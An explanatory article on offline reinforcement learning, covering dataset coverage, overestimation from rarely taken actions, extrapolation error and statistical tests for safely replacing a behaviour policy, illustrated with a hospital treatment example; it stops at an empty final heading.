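# Optimising a policy from limited data with low coverage, and when to keep the behaviour policy

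## Learning a policy from a fixed record of decisions

Offline reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn a policy, or rule for making decisions, from a fixed dataset of past decisions. Some papers call this batch reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, in which a program acts, observes the result, adjusts and acts again. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline setting as one where the data is collected once and stays unchanged during training, and the policy is used only after training ends.

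Learning from a fixed record is most appealing where trials are expensive or harmful. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point to clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems, where people are part of the environment and are hard to simulate accurately. These settings usually have records already, because normal operation produces them. But the records contain very little about decisions that were rarely made and nothing about those never tried.

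Suppose a clinician sees each hospital patient with dangerously low blood pressure every few hours and chooses whether to give fluids, give a drug that tightens the blood vessels, or wait. The hospital keeps one row of data for each decision. The patient's condition (pressure, heart rate, lab results, time since admission) is the state, s, and the clinician's choice is the action, a. The reward, r, is a number for how well things went, which in this example is 1 when a patient leaves hospital alive and 0 at every other moment. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

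The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the recorded decisions. In a hospital it combines the habits of many clinicians, and probably nobody has written it down. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, note that medical records commonly contain the observations and actions but not the policy, so they estimate it by counting. If clinicians gave fluids on 30 of the 40 recorded occasions when a patient was in a given state, the estimated probability of giving fluids in that state is 0.75.

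### Markov decision processes and values

The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the reward R(s, a), a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. For the hospital, this assumption fails whenever something that affects the patient's future, such as a nurse's impression, is missing from the chart.

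The discount factor γ gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of γ^t, so later rewards count for less. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon because rewards much further off than that barely affect the total. It is 10 decisions when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. If no reward exceeds R_max, the discounted total cannot exceed R_max/(1 − γ), usually written V_max.

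Two functions describe how good a policy π is. V_π(s) is the expected discounted total of rewards for someone who starts in state s and follows π. Q_π(s, a) is the same quantity for someone who takes action a first and follows π only afterwards. Averaging V_π over the starting states gives one number for the whole policy, J(π). The advantage of an action is the difference

A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s).

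Suppose that 80% of patients in some state survive under the clinicians' usual practice, and that 83% would survive if the clinicians always gave fluids next and then continued as usual. Ignoring discounting, fluids have an advantage of 0.03 in that state. A policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero, so if one of the clinicians' regular choices is better than their average, another must be worse.

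### The performance difference lemma

Most guarantees about replacing one policy with another rest on an identity that Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved. Write β for the behaviour policy and π for the learned one. Then

J(π) − J(β) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_β(s, a)], with s drawn from d_π and a drawn from π in state s.

Here d_π is the discounted occupancy of π, the share of its discounted time that π spends in each state: d_π(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s), where s_t is the state after t steps under π. The gain from switching equals the effective horizon times the average advantage, relative to the old policy, of the new policy's actions in the states the new policy visits.

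*Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) gives a one-page proof that switches from β to π one decision at a time. If π makes the first decision and β makes the rest, the total changes, by definition, by the expected advantage of that first choice. If π also makes the second decision, the total changes again by γ times the expected advantage of the second choice, in whatever state π's first choice led to. The sum of these changes over all decisions is the difference between the two policies' totals.

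Suppose γ = 0.99 and the learned policy agrees with the clinicians everywhere except in one state, where it spends 5% of its discounted time. If its choice there has an advantage of 0.02, the identity gives a gain of 100 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1. If the learner inferred the wrong sign from the data and the true advantage is −0.02, the return falls by 0.1 instead. An error of a few hundredths in the estimated advantage can have a larger effect on the return because the decision recurs.

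The formula uses the new policy's occupancy, but the data come from states that the old policy visited. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch and show that it matters less when the new policy makes only a small, randomly chosen fraction α of the decisions. The gain is then roughly α/(1 − γ) times the average advantage in the states the *old* policy visits, and the possible error grows only with the square of α. If the new policy makes every decision (α = 1), performance can fall a long way even when this average advantage is positive.

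### The dataset and the model estimated from it

The dataset is a list of n rows, each holding a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The count n(s, a) is the number of rows in which action a appears with state s, and n(s, a, s′) is the number of those in which s′ came next. The simplest way to use the list is to treat observed frequencies as true probabilities:

estimated P(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a),

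with the average recorded reward for the pair as the estimate of R(s, a). One can then compute the best policy for this estimated MDP as though it were the real one. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, call that procedure Basic RL and use it as the plain method against which to compare safer ones.

The accuracy of these estimates depends on the counts. If the hospital gave a treatment to four patients in some state and three recovered, the estimate is 75%, and one different outcome would have moved it by 25 points. With 400 patients, one outcome moves it by a quarter of a point. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the count, so a hundred times as many rows make it ten times smaller. When the count is zero, the formula is undefined, and the algorithm's designer has to choose a substitute. Low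 counts add noise to the estimates, and a procedure that looks for the highest estimate tends to pick ones that are too high.

### Coverage

Coverage is how well the dataset represents the state-action pairs that a given policy would visit. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient. Let d_π(s, a) be the share of its discounted time in which π meets state s and takes action a, and let μ(s, a) be the share of that pair in the distribution the data came from. The coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

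C_π = max over all pairs (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

Suppose a proposed policy would give the drug to patients with failing kidneys in 20% of its decisions, and clinicians did so in 0.5% of theirs. The ratio for this pair of patient state and action is 0.20/0.005 = 40, so C_π = 40 if no other pair has a higher ratio. If clinicians had never given the drug to these patients, C_π would be infinite.

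Jiang and Xie show how the coefficient enters the accuracy of an estimate. For one standard method of estimating J(π) from n rows, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor, no more than

V_max/(1 − γ) × √( C_π × log(|F|/δ) / n ),

where |F| is the number of candidate Q functions that the method chooses among. (The bound also needs F to be closed under one step of lookahead, a condition that more data cannot supply.) A policy with a coefficient of 40 needs forty times as many rows as a policy with a coefficient of 1 for the same guarantee.

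Since n and C_π appear separately, a dataset can fail in two easily confused ways: it can be small, with few rows of anything, or narrow, with nearly all its rows about the same few choices, however many rows it has. With a single state and two treatments, the coefficient for always choosing one treatment is one divided by that treatment's share of the data, as Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. A randomised trial with 200 patients, half on each treatment, gives a coefficient of 2 for the drug and about 100 relevant rows. A hospital archive with 100,000 rows, in which clinicians chose the drug once in 10,000 times, gives a coefficient of 10,000 and about ten relevant rows. The archive is five hundred times larger than the trial, but its estimate for the drug has about three times the error. Collecting more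 records of the same kind would reduce that error slowly, and would not help at all if clinicians never chose the drug.

That last statement holds only when the learner must estimate every pair from its own rows. Jiang and Xie show that if Q is a linear function of known features of the state and action, the data need only cover the directions in which those features vary, and the estimate can be sound even where C_π is infinite. For instance, a model that treats dose as a number can estimate the value of 15 milligrams from patients who received 10 and 20. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the features, and it cannot be checked using the rows for 10 and 20.

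The hospital also cannot look up C_π directly. It can get the counts from its records, but d_π depends on where the new policy would lead patients, and therefore on the transition probabilities the hospital is trying to estimate.

How much coverage a method needs depends on which policies it must evaluate accurately. All-policy coverage means that C_π is below some bound for every policy under consideration. A method that picks the policy with the highest estimate needs something like this, because it can pick a bad policy if that policy is poorly covered and its estimate happens to be too high. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, calls the condition fairly strong and gives the example of Go, where some policy can reach almost any position. Collecting data uniformly over all pairs would satisfy the condition, but the coefficient, and with it the amount of data needed, then grows with the number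 of states. Jiang and Xie describe a worse case, in which every sequence of actions leads to its own separate state, as in a branching tree. With two actions and 20 decisions, there are 2^20 (1,048,576) paths, and no dataset can bring the largest coefficient below that number.

Single-policy coverage requires C_π to be moderate for only one policy worth matching, typically a very good one. Some methods that treat poorly covered actions cautiously have guarantees under this weaker condition.

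The behaviour policy β has good coverage almost by construction. If the rows of data follow its discounted occupancy, then d_β and μ are the same distribution and C_β = 1, the lowest possible value. The records are then about as informative about how well the clinicians already do as records of their size can be. Any other policy has worse coverage, and the gap grows with its distance from what the clinicians did.

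### Safe policy improvement

A hospital that already has a working practice will care less about finding the best possible policy than about not making things worse. Simão and colleagues write the requirement as

Pr( J(π) ≥ J(β) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The learned policy must perform at most a margin ζ worse than the behaviour policy, with probability at least 1 − δ. With ζ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and survival as the reward, the hospital accepts a 5% risk that the new policy lowers survival by more than one percentage point. In this version, the true environment is fixed and the probability is over the datasets the hospital could have collected. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian version, in which the probability is over the environments that remain plausible given the data. The two versions can differ when data are scarce, because the Bayesian one depends on prior beliefs about the environment.

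The behaviour policy meets the safety requirement even with ζ and δ both zero, so a method could be perfectly safe by never changing the policy. The requirement is therefore useful only together with a second aim. Laroche and colleagues look for the policy with the highest value in the estimated MDP among those that perform at most ζ worse than the behaviour policy in every environment consistent with the data. An environment is consistent if each transition probability and reward lies within an error margin of its estimate. The margin for a state-action pair depends on how often that pair appears in the data.

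δ limits how often the policy falls short by more than ζ, and places no limit on how far. Two methods might each do worse than the clinicians in 1% of cases, one by a single point of survival and the other by thirty. To tell them apart, researchers use the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average result over the worst given percentage of runs. A run here is a whole repetition of the learning process, rather than one patient's stay. Laroche and colleagues generated a random dataset in a simulated environment, trained a policy on it, measured how well that policy really performed, and did this 100,000 times. Their 1% CVaR is the mean over the 1,000 worst runs. This is possible only in simulation, where data are free and the true value of a policy is there to measure. A hospital has one dataset and gets one run, and it cannot tell from the inside whether that run is among the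 worst 1%.

After learning a policy, the hospital has three options. It can deploy the learned policy, trusting estimates that may be based on a handful of patients. It can keep the behaviour policy and give up any improvement the records would have supported. Or it can combine the two, following the learned policy for some decisions and leaving the others to the clinicians, but then it needs a rule for deciding which policy to use for each decision.

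## Why the learned policy can be worse than the one that collected the data

A learned policy can fail badly even without a neural network or a long sequence of decisions. This can happen in a problem with one state and 21 actions, each of which gives a reward of either 1 or 0. Action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.65, and each of the other twenty does so with probability 0.3. The behaviour policy nearly always chose A, so the dataset has 1,000 rows for A and one row for each of the others. The behaviour policy's expected reward is therefore (1,000 × 0.65 + 20 × 0.3) / 1,020, or about 0.643 per decision.

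Suppose a learner picks the action with the highest average reward in the data. A's average will be close to 0.65, since the typical error over 1,000 such rows is about 0.015. Each of the other twenty actions has a single row, so its average is either 0 or 1, and any average of 1 is higher than A's. The chance that all twenty rewards were 0 is 0.7^20, about 0.0008, so the learner picks a bad action about 99.9% of the time. Its expected reward is then 0.3, less than half of the behaviour policy's, although the estimate for the chosen action was 1.

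The best policy here is to choose A every time. Its concentrability coefficient is 1,020/1,000 = 1.02, almost the lowest possible, so the dataset has ample data on A. The learner still misses the best policy because of the other twenty actions, each of which has a coefficient of 1,020.

More data helps, but slowly. With ten times as many rows for every action, A has 10,000 and each of the others has ten. A bad action then needs at least seven payments out of ten to beat A, which has a probability of about 1.06%. The chance that at least one of the twenty beats A is 1 − (1 − 0.0106)^20, or about 19%. The learner then averages 0.81 × 0.65 + 0.19 × 0.3 ≈ 0.58, still below the behaviour policy's 0.643. The learner needs about twenty times the original data to match the behaviour policy.

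The learner also had little to gain. Always choosing A improves on the behaviour policy by 0.007, whereas a bad action loses 0.343. The learner would have to choose A about 98% of the time to match the behaviour policy.

### The optimiser's curse

The actions in this example were not chosen for hidden reasons, as they often are in medical records, and each observed average is an unbiased estimate of the true one. The bias enters when the learner compares the averages and keeps the highest, because an estimate is more likely to be the highest if it is too high by chance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the true value of an option chosen this way is lower on average than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased.

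Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration has three options, all truly worth 0, and an estimate of each with a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 options it averages about 2, according to Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, as cited in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). The gap between the highest estimate and the chosen option's true value shrinks when the options truly differ, but slowly. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose true values lie one standard error apart. The decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, but should still expect the result to fall 0.54 short of the estimate, rather than the 0.22 given in the original paper.

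Every estimate in their illustration is equally noisy, so if nothing else distinguishes the options, picking the highest estimate is still the best choice. The curse only affects how much one should expect from it. But in a record of past decisions, the rarely taken actions have the noisiest and so the most extreme estimates, and picking the highest estimate tends to select one of those actions.

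Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a more extreme example with 1,000 actions. One action yields a reward with probability 0.99 and has 10,000 rows of data. Each of the others yields a reward with probability 0.01 and has one row. Picking the action with the highest average reward in the data misses the good action more than 99.99% of the time. They acknowledge that the example may look contrived, but reply that a learner facing many states is choosing among a very large number of whole policies. With three treatments and 20 patient states, there are 3^20 policies, or about 3.5 billion.

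That number somewhat overstates the problem, because all 3.5 billion policies draw on the same 60 state-action pairs, so their errors are far from independent. But the learner picks the treatment with the highest estimated value separately in each of the 20 states, which tends to favour overestimated treatments. These overestimates add up across states, whereas errors in random directions would partly cancel.

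### Why overestimates do more damage than underestimates

Buckman and colleagues prove a bound on how much a decision-maker can lose by trusting estimates. Write f(x) for the true value of an option x, which can be an action or a whole policy, and f̂(x) for its estimate. Let x* be the option with the highest true value and x̂ the one with the highest estimate. Then

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of ( [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] ) + max over x of ( f̂(x) − f(x) ).

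The bound follows from writing the loss as the sum of f(x*) − f̂(x̂) and f̂(x̂) − f(x̂). Since x̂ has the highest estimate, the first term is the smallest value of f(x*) − f̂(x) over all x, which is the minimum in the bound. The second term is the overestimate for the chosen option, which cannot exceed the largest overestimate for any option.

The minimum is small as long as one reasonably good option has an estimate that is not much too low, even if all the other options are underestimated. In the 21-action example, about fourteen of the rare actions have an average of 0 when their true value is 0.3, and this does no harm. The maximum, however, is large if the estimate for any single option is far too high.

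In the example, the highest estimate is 1 and the best true value is 0.65, so the minimum is 0.65 − 1 = −0.35. The largest overestimate is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Adding the two gives a bound of 0.35, which is exactly what the learner loses by not choosing A. Buckman and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, so no general argument from the same quantities could give a smaller one.

They then apply it to what they call naïve algorithms, which take the data at face value, as Basic RL does. The deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that estimates Q with a neural network, is another of these when it trains on a fixed dataset. Let u(π) be a margin of error for the estimated value of policy π, wide enough to hold for all policies at once with probability at least 1 − δ. With that probability, the policy that a naïve algorithm picks falls short of the best policy π* by at most

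min over π of ( [J(π*) − J(π)] + u(π) ) + max over π of u(π).

A hospital can make the minimum small by including the records of good clinicians. The maximum is small only under the all-policy coverage condition, which requires the data to determine the value of every policy fairly accurately, including terrible ones that no clinician would consider.

An upper bound limits how large the loss can be, but doesn't show that losses are usually that large. Buckman and colleagues argue that on real problems they usually will be, because most policies are bad and most are poorly covered by the data. The policy with the highest estimated value is then probably a bad one whose value has been overestimated.

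The argument is informal, and the paper's experiments support it only partly. The experiments trained policies on 500,000 recorded steps in four small video games (the MinAtar suite), with behaviour policies ranging from near-optimal to random. The naïve algorithm did well on random data and poorly on near-optimal data, as one might expect from the bound. But in one game, Freeway, it came close to optimal when the behaviour policy was a mixture of the near-optimal and random policies, while a more cautious algorithm barely improved on imitation.

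### How errors spread over several decisions

When decisions follow one another, the learner cannot read the value of an action directly from the recorded rewards, because that value also depends on what happens later. A common solution is fitted-Q, which Jiang and Xie present as the prototype of many popular methods. To evaluate a policy π, start from any guess at Q and compute for each row (s, a, r, s′) the target

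r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′)).

The learner then fits a new Q to these targets and repeats the process. Using one estimate to build another is called bootstrapping. To search for the best policy, the learner replaces π(s′) with the action that has the highest current estimate in s′.

The reward r in the target comes from the data, but the rest is an estimate for an action that perhaps nobody took in state s′. Suppose the 21 actions above are available in state Y, and almost all patients in Y came from state X, where clinicians gave fluids 1,000 times and Y followed every time. The target in each of those 1,000 rows contains the highest estimate in Y, which is 1 when it should be 0.65. With γ = 0.99, the learner values fluids in X at 0.99 instead of the correct 0.64. The 1,000 rows are strong evidence that fluids lead to Y, but they don't prevent this error, because it comes from the estimate in Y.

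The error then passes to the states that lead to X. Ten decisions before Y, about 90% of the error remains (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). The learner may therefore steer patients towards Y many decisions in advance, even if that means avoiding states whose values it has estimated well.

Errors accumulate if every step adds a new one. An overestimate of 0.01 per step builds up to 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 when γ = 0.99. In the hospital example, where the only reward is 1 for survival, that error is as large as the highest possible true value.

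Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, derive an exact formula for this process when the learner estimates transitions by counting. Let ε(s, a) be the true value of a pair under policy π minus its estimated value, and let P̂ be the observed frequency of each next state. Then

ε(s, a) = Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] × [r + γ Q̂(s′, π)] + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ε(s′, π),

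where both sums run over the next states s′, and Q̂(s′, π) and ε(s′, π) are averages over the actions π takes there. The error for a pair consists of the mistake in its own transition frequencies, weighted by how much the next states seem to be worth, plus the discounted error of those next states.

The formula also shows that the estimate for a policy is exact if each action always has the same outcome in a given state and the data include every action the policy takes, in the state where it takes it. A single row is then enough to learn each outcome. If outcomes involve chance, as they do in a hospital, the observed frequencies may never match the true ones exactly.

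Long sequences of decisions may be one reason why very large datasets have not solved the problem. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), many offline methods levelled off well below the best possible performance on difficult tasks, even with datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. The experiments suggest that the long horizon was the main cause, and techniques that shortened it helped substantially.

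### Values for actions that nobody tried

A table of counts shows which pairs have no rows, but a neural network, which is a function with parameters fitted to the recorded pairs, returns a number for any state and any action. For an action far from the data, that number depends on the shape the function happened to take. Suppose clinicians gave doses between 10 and 20 milligrams of a drug, and survival rose from 60% at the low end to 70% at the high end. A straight line through those points puts survival at 110% for a dose of 60 milligrams, and a program that picks the action with the highest value would recommend the largest dose it could. A neural network fits curves that are harder to inspect, and nothing in its training constrains them where there are no data.

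A learner can assign an unrealistic value to a state-action pair that it has not seen, which Fujimoto and colleagues call extrapolation error. Missing data is the most obvious cause. They add that training weights each pair in proportion to its frequency in the dataset, so a network can also be inaccurate for pairs that are present but rare, and the new policy may visit those pairs often.

A two-state example shows that the learned policy can be worse even when the dataset contains no noise or bad decisions. The reward is 1 for taking action b in state 0 and 0 otherwise. The dataset records optimal behaviour, which is to take b in state 0, leading to state 1, and then a in state 1, leading back to state 0. Kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method, estimates an action's value from rows in which the same action appears with similar states. Each action has only one row, so it gets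 the same value in both states. With γ = 0.9, the method values b at 5.26 and a at 4.74, which is correct for the state-action pairs in the data. But the learned policy then chooses b in state 1 as well, where the reward is 0.

In online reinforcement learning, an agent that overestimates an action will usually try it, observe a poor result and lower the estimate. An offline learner can't try the action before deployment, so the overestimate remains, and bootstrapping spreads it to the estimated values of other states.

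### Experiments on extrapolation error

Fujimoto and colleagues measured the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), then a leading method for continuous actions, which trains one network to estimate Q and another to choose actions with high estimates. In each experiment, one DDPG agent acted in the simulator to produce the data, and another trained on those data without acting. They ran every experiment with five random seeds.

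| Dataset | How the acting agent produced it | What happened to the agent that only had the data |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything it did in 1 million steps of training, with a lot of random noise in its actions for variety | Performed worse than the acting agent, with very unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | The steps of its own training, with less noise, while the other agent trained on the same rows | Performed worse in every single trial |
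| Imitation | 1 million steps after its training had ended, as an expert | Soon left the expert's actions and failed to learn, while its value estimates diverged |

The concurrent experiment is the most surprising, because both agents trained with the same algorithm on the same data. They differed in their starting points and in which of them chose the actions. When the acting agent overestimated an action, it tended to take that action, and the outcome entered the dataset. The other agent did not choose actions, so overestimating a different action did not add that action's outcome to the dataset.

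Thin coverage may not explain all of this. Fujimoto and colleagues designed the final buffer to be broad, but training on it was still unstable. Buckman and colleagues point to other evidence that naïve deep learning methods sometimes collapse even on large and varied datasets, because of separate instabilities in training neural networks.

Two further results from Fujimoto and colleagues support extrapolation error as a major cause. On two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, 5,000 steps of random actions gave enough coverage for DDPG to learn successfully. On the imitation data, as they let a more restricted algorithm choose actions further from the recorded ones, its performance dropped and its value estimates became less stable.

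The problem also occurred in Atari games, where the actions are joystick moves and button presses rather than the continuous movements of a robot. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that, on several games, the standard algorithms of the time did worse than the single behaviour policy that had collected their data.

Many later methods keep the learned policy close to the data, but the old failure returns when this constraint is loose. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) varied the strength of the constraint in TD3+BC, a widely used method that rewards actions for high estimated value and penalises them for distance from the recorded ones. The tests used nine simulated locomotion tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

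The mean score was 66.6 at the tighter settings, 41.9 at intermediate ones and 19.3 at the loosest, where two-thirds of the combinations of task and setting scored below 20. Choi and colleagues ended the tighter range at the best-performing setting, so some of the decline comes from that choice, but scores keep falling well beyond that point.

A table of common failures in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists extrapolation error as the likely cause when a policy has very high predicted values but performs poorly. A hospital with only its records would see the high predictions before deployment, but the poor performance only afterwards.

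### Why more data from the same policy may not help

In the 21-action example, ten times the data helped because every action had ten times as many rows. Suppose instead that the behaviour policy now always chooses A, and the clinic adds a million rows, all for A. The estimate for A becomes almost exact, but the learner still picks a bad action 99.9% of the time. In the bound for naïve algorithms, the new rows reduce the margin of error for policies close to the behaviour policy but don't change the maximum over all policies.

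A more careful learner would choose A, but it would also learn nothing new about the alternatives. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that no method can reliably beat the behaviour policy in parts of the problem that the data doesn't cover.

A worse behaviour policy can produce a more useful dataset. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) gives an example from factory scheduling, where a program assigns jobs to machines. The range of state-action pairs in the training data mattered more for performance than the quality of the recorded schedules. Random schedules covered about twice as many distinct pairs as a dataset that combined standard scheduling rules with the solutions of a search algorithm.

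The paper attributes the result to two features of scheduling. The reward at each step matches the final objective exactly, and every schedule takes the same number of steps. Neither holds in a hospital, where the outcome may come weeks after the decision and some patients stay much longer than others. Even if both did, a hospital could not treat patients at random to collect more varied data.

In these comparisons, the outcomes and states usually differ along with the behaviour policy. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation that varies only the behaviour policy. In each round, the program is given some characteristics of a person, takes one action and receives a reward of 0 or 1. The behaviour policy mostly follows a rule that strongly favours a few actions for each type of person. With probability ε, it picks at random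 among all K actions instead.

Every action therefore has a probability of at least ε/K for every person. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, this minimum is 1%, so each action is expected to appear in at least 100 rows of a 10,000-row dataset. With ε = 0.001, the expected minimum falls to one row per action.

Girard and colleagues lowered the minimum step by step, trained four methods on the resulting data and calculated the exact value of each learned policy. All four methods produced worse policies as the minimum fell. Their own method, which penalises policies whose estimated value is uncertain, outperformed the three standard methods at every level. Its lead was clearest at moderate levels of overlap, and it also did poorly when the minimum became extremely small. The people and the rewards were the same at every level, so the problem had not become harder. Because each round has only one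 decision, the decline cannot come from errors that spread through bootstrapping.

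## Keeping the behaviour policy unless the new one passes a statistical test

One response to these failures is to leave the learning algorithm unchanged and test the policy it produces on data that was not used to find it. How the policy was found matters little if it passes, as with a new drug in a clinical trial. The decision-maker accepts or rejects the policy as a whole, and keeps using the behaviour policy if the new one is rejected.

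*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm based on this view. The user sets a performance floor, normally the behaviour policy's own average return, and an acceptable error rate δ. The algorithm returns either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found", and the probability that it returns a policy below the floor is at most δ.

The guarantee assumes very little about the learner. The candidate can come from a neural network with badly wrong value estimates, because the test doesn't use them. The guarantee also holds when the recorded state isn't Markov, for example when the record contains only partial observations of the true state. But the test requires the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions, and it assumes that the environment stays the same after deployment.

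### Choosing one candidate and testing it once

The algorithm puts a fifth of the recorded trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set. A trajectory is one complete sequence of decisions, such as those made during a patient's stay in hospital. The algorithm uses the training set to find a single candidate policy. It then uses the test set to compute a lower confidence bound, a number that the candidate's true return exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. It outputs the candidate only if this bound reaches the floor.

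Any learning method could produce the candidate policy, but Thomas and colleagues also use the training set to predict whether a policy will pass the test. Among the policies likely to pass, they choose the one with the highest estimated return. If none looks likely to pass, they choose the one with the highest predicted bound.

With few trajectories, this search overfits and finds policies that look certain to pass the test but then fail it. A more careful version considers only mixtures, which follow a new policy with probability α and the initial policy otherwise. It sets α by cross-validation. If the initial policy gives fluids 40% of the time in some state, a mixture with α = 0.5 can give them between 20% and 70% of the time.

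### Importance weighting

The hospital wants to know how patients would fare under the candidate policy, but the test set records how they fared under the clinicians. Importance weighting uses these records to estimate outcomes under the candidate policy by counting some patients more heavily than others.

The probability of a trajectory τ under the behaviour policy β is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by β(a_t | s_t) and by P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). Under the candidate π it is the same product with π in place of β. In the ratio of the two, everything that depends on the environment cancels, leaving the importance weight

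w(τ) = Π π(a_t | s_t) / β(a_t | s_t), multiplied over all T decisions.

The importance-weighted return is w(τ) × R(τ), where R(τ) is the trajectory's return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its expected value under β is

Σ Pr_β(τ) × w(τ) × R(τ) = Σ Pr_π(τ) × R(τ) = J(π).

The average over the test set is therefore an unbiased estimate of the candidate's return, obtained without running the candidate or modelling the environment. But if π takes actions that β never takes, the sum omits the trajectories that contain them, and the estimate is too low on average. In a safety test, an underestimate is preferable to an overestimate because it makes the test less likely to accept a worse policy.

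This estimate can have high variance. Suppose clinicians choose between two treatments by tossing a coin at each decision, and the candidate policy always gives the first. Each decision multiplies a patient's weight by 2 if the patient received the first treatment and by 0 otherwise. After ten decisions, about one patient in 1,024 has a weight of 1,024 and all the others have a weight of zero. In a dataset of 10,000 patients, the outcomes of only about ten contribute to the estimate.

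The weight varies much less for a candidate closer to the coin toss. If that candidate gives the first treatment 60% of the time, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8, and their mean square is 1.04. Over ten decisions the mean square of the weight is 1.04^10, or about 1.5, compared with 1,024 for the other candidate. Since the average weight is always 1, the variances are about 0.5 and 1,023. But the mean square grows with each decision, and after 100 decisions it is about 50 even for the closer candidate.

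### Exact and approximate bounds

The simplest lower bound is Hoeffding's. If n independent values have an average of X̄ and a range of width b, the bound is

X̄ − b × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

It holds for any sample size and any distribution within that range. But b depends on the largest possible weight. For the candidate that always gives the first treatment, b is 1,024, so with 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05 the margin is 12.5, even though no true return exceeds 1.

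Thomas and colleagues use a different inequality, which caps each weighted return at a level c and accounts for how much the capped values vary. Capping can only lower the average, so the lower bound remains valid. They use a twentieth of the test data to choose c.

They also try two bounds that are usually tighter but rely on approximations. Student's t-test subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the average, about 1.65 when δ = 0.05 and n is large. The statistical bootstrap (unrelated to the bootstrapping of value estimates) resamples the test set with replacement 2,000 times and derives the bound from the spread of the resulting averages.

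| Bound | What it relies on | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | A known range | Exact |
| Capped inequality | No negative values | Exact |
| Student's t | An average that is close to normally distributed | Approximate |
| Bootstrap | A test set that resembles the distribution behind it | Approximate |

Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm "safe" when it uses the capped inequality and only "semi-safe" when it uses the t-test or bootstrap. They compared the three methods on samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a distribution with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns. A 95% lower bound should exceed the true mean in at most 5% of trials. The capped inequality's bound never did in 100,000 trials, so it was far more cautious than necessary. The t-test's error rate rose towards 5% as the samples grew, and the bootstrap's stayed around 5%. Thomas (2015) reports in *Safe Reinforcement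 Learning* that the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5% in a run of a million trials.

### Experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 4 × 4 grid that a program has to cross, on Mountain Car (a standard simulation of an underpowered car on a hill) and on a simulation of online advertising built from a large company's data. They set δ to 0.05 and the floor to the initial policy's estimated performance.

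The single-test version was run 100 times on Mountain Car at each of several dataset sizes. With 50 trajectories, the capped inequality never accepted a new policy. It produced improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when the search used cross-validated mixtures. The t-test needed less data, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three tests led to an optimal policy.

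In a repeated version, the program deploys each accepted policy, collects new trajectories with it and tests again. With the bootstrap, this produced improvements after as few as 50 trajectories. After 200 trajectories on Mountain Car, the repeated version with an approximate bound reached a normalised return between 0.70 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single test on the same amount of data. Better policies produce data about better parts of the problem, but a hospital limited to its existing records can't collect that data.

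The algorithm wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time on Mountain Car and never on the other two problems. The advertising result comes from only ten trials, though. Even if one trial in twenty contained an error, all ten would be free of errors about 60% of the time.

The dissertation gives an advertising example with 100,000 trajectories. People clicked on 0.432% of the current policy's advertisements, and the 95% lower confidence bound on the candidate's click rate was 0.447%, so the candidate passed. Its true rate in the simulation was about 0.496%, a 15% improvement, but the bound established an improvement of only about 3.5% at that confidence level.

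### The test on a problem with one decision

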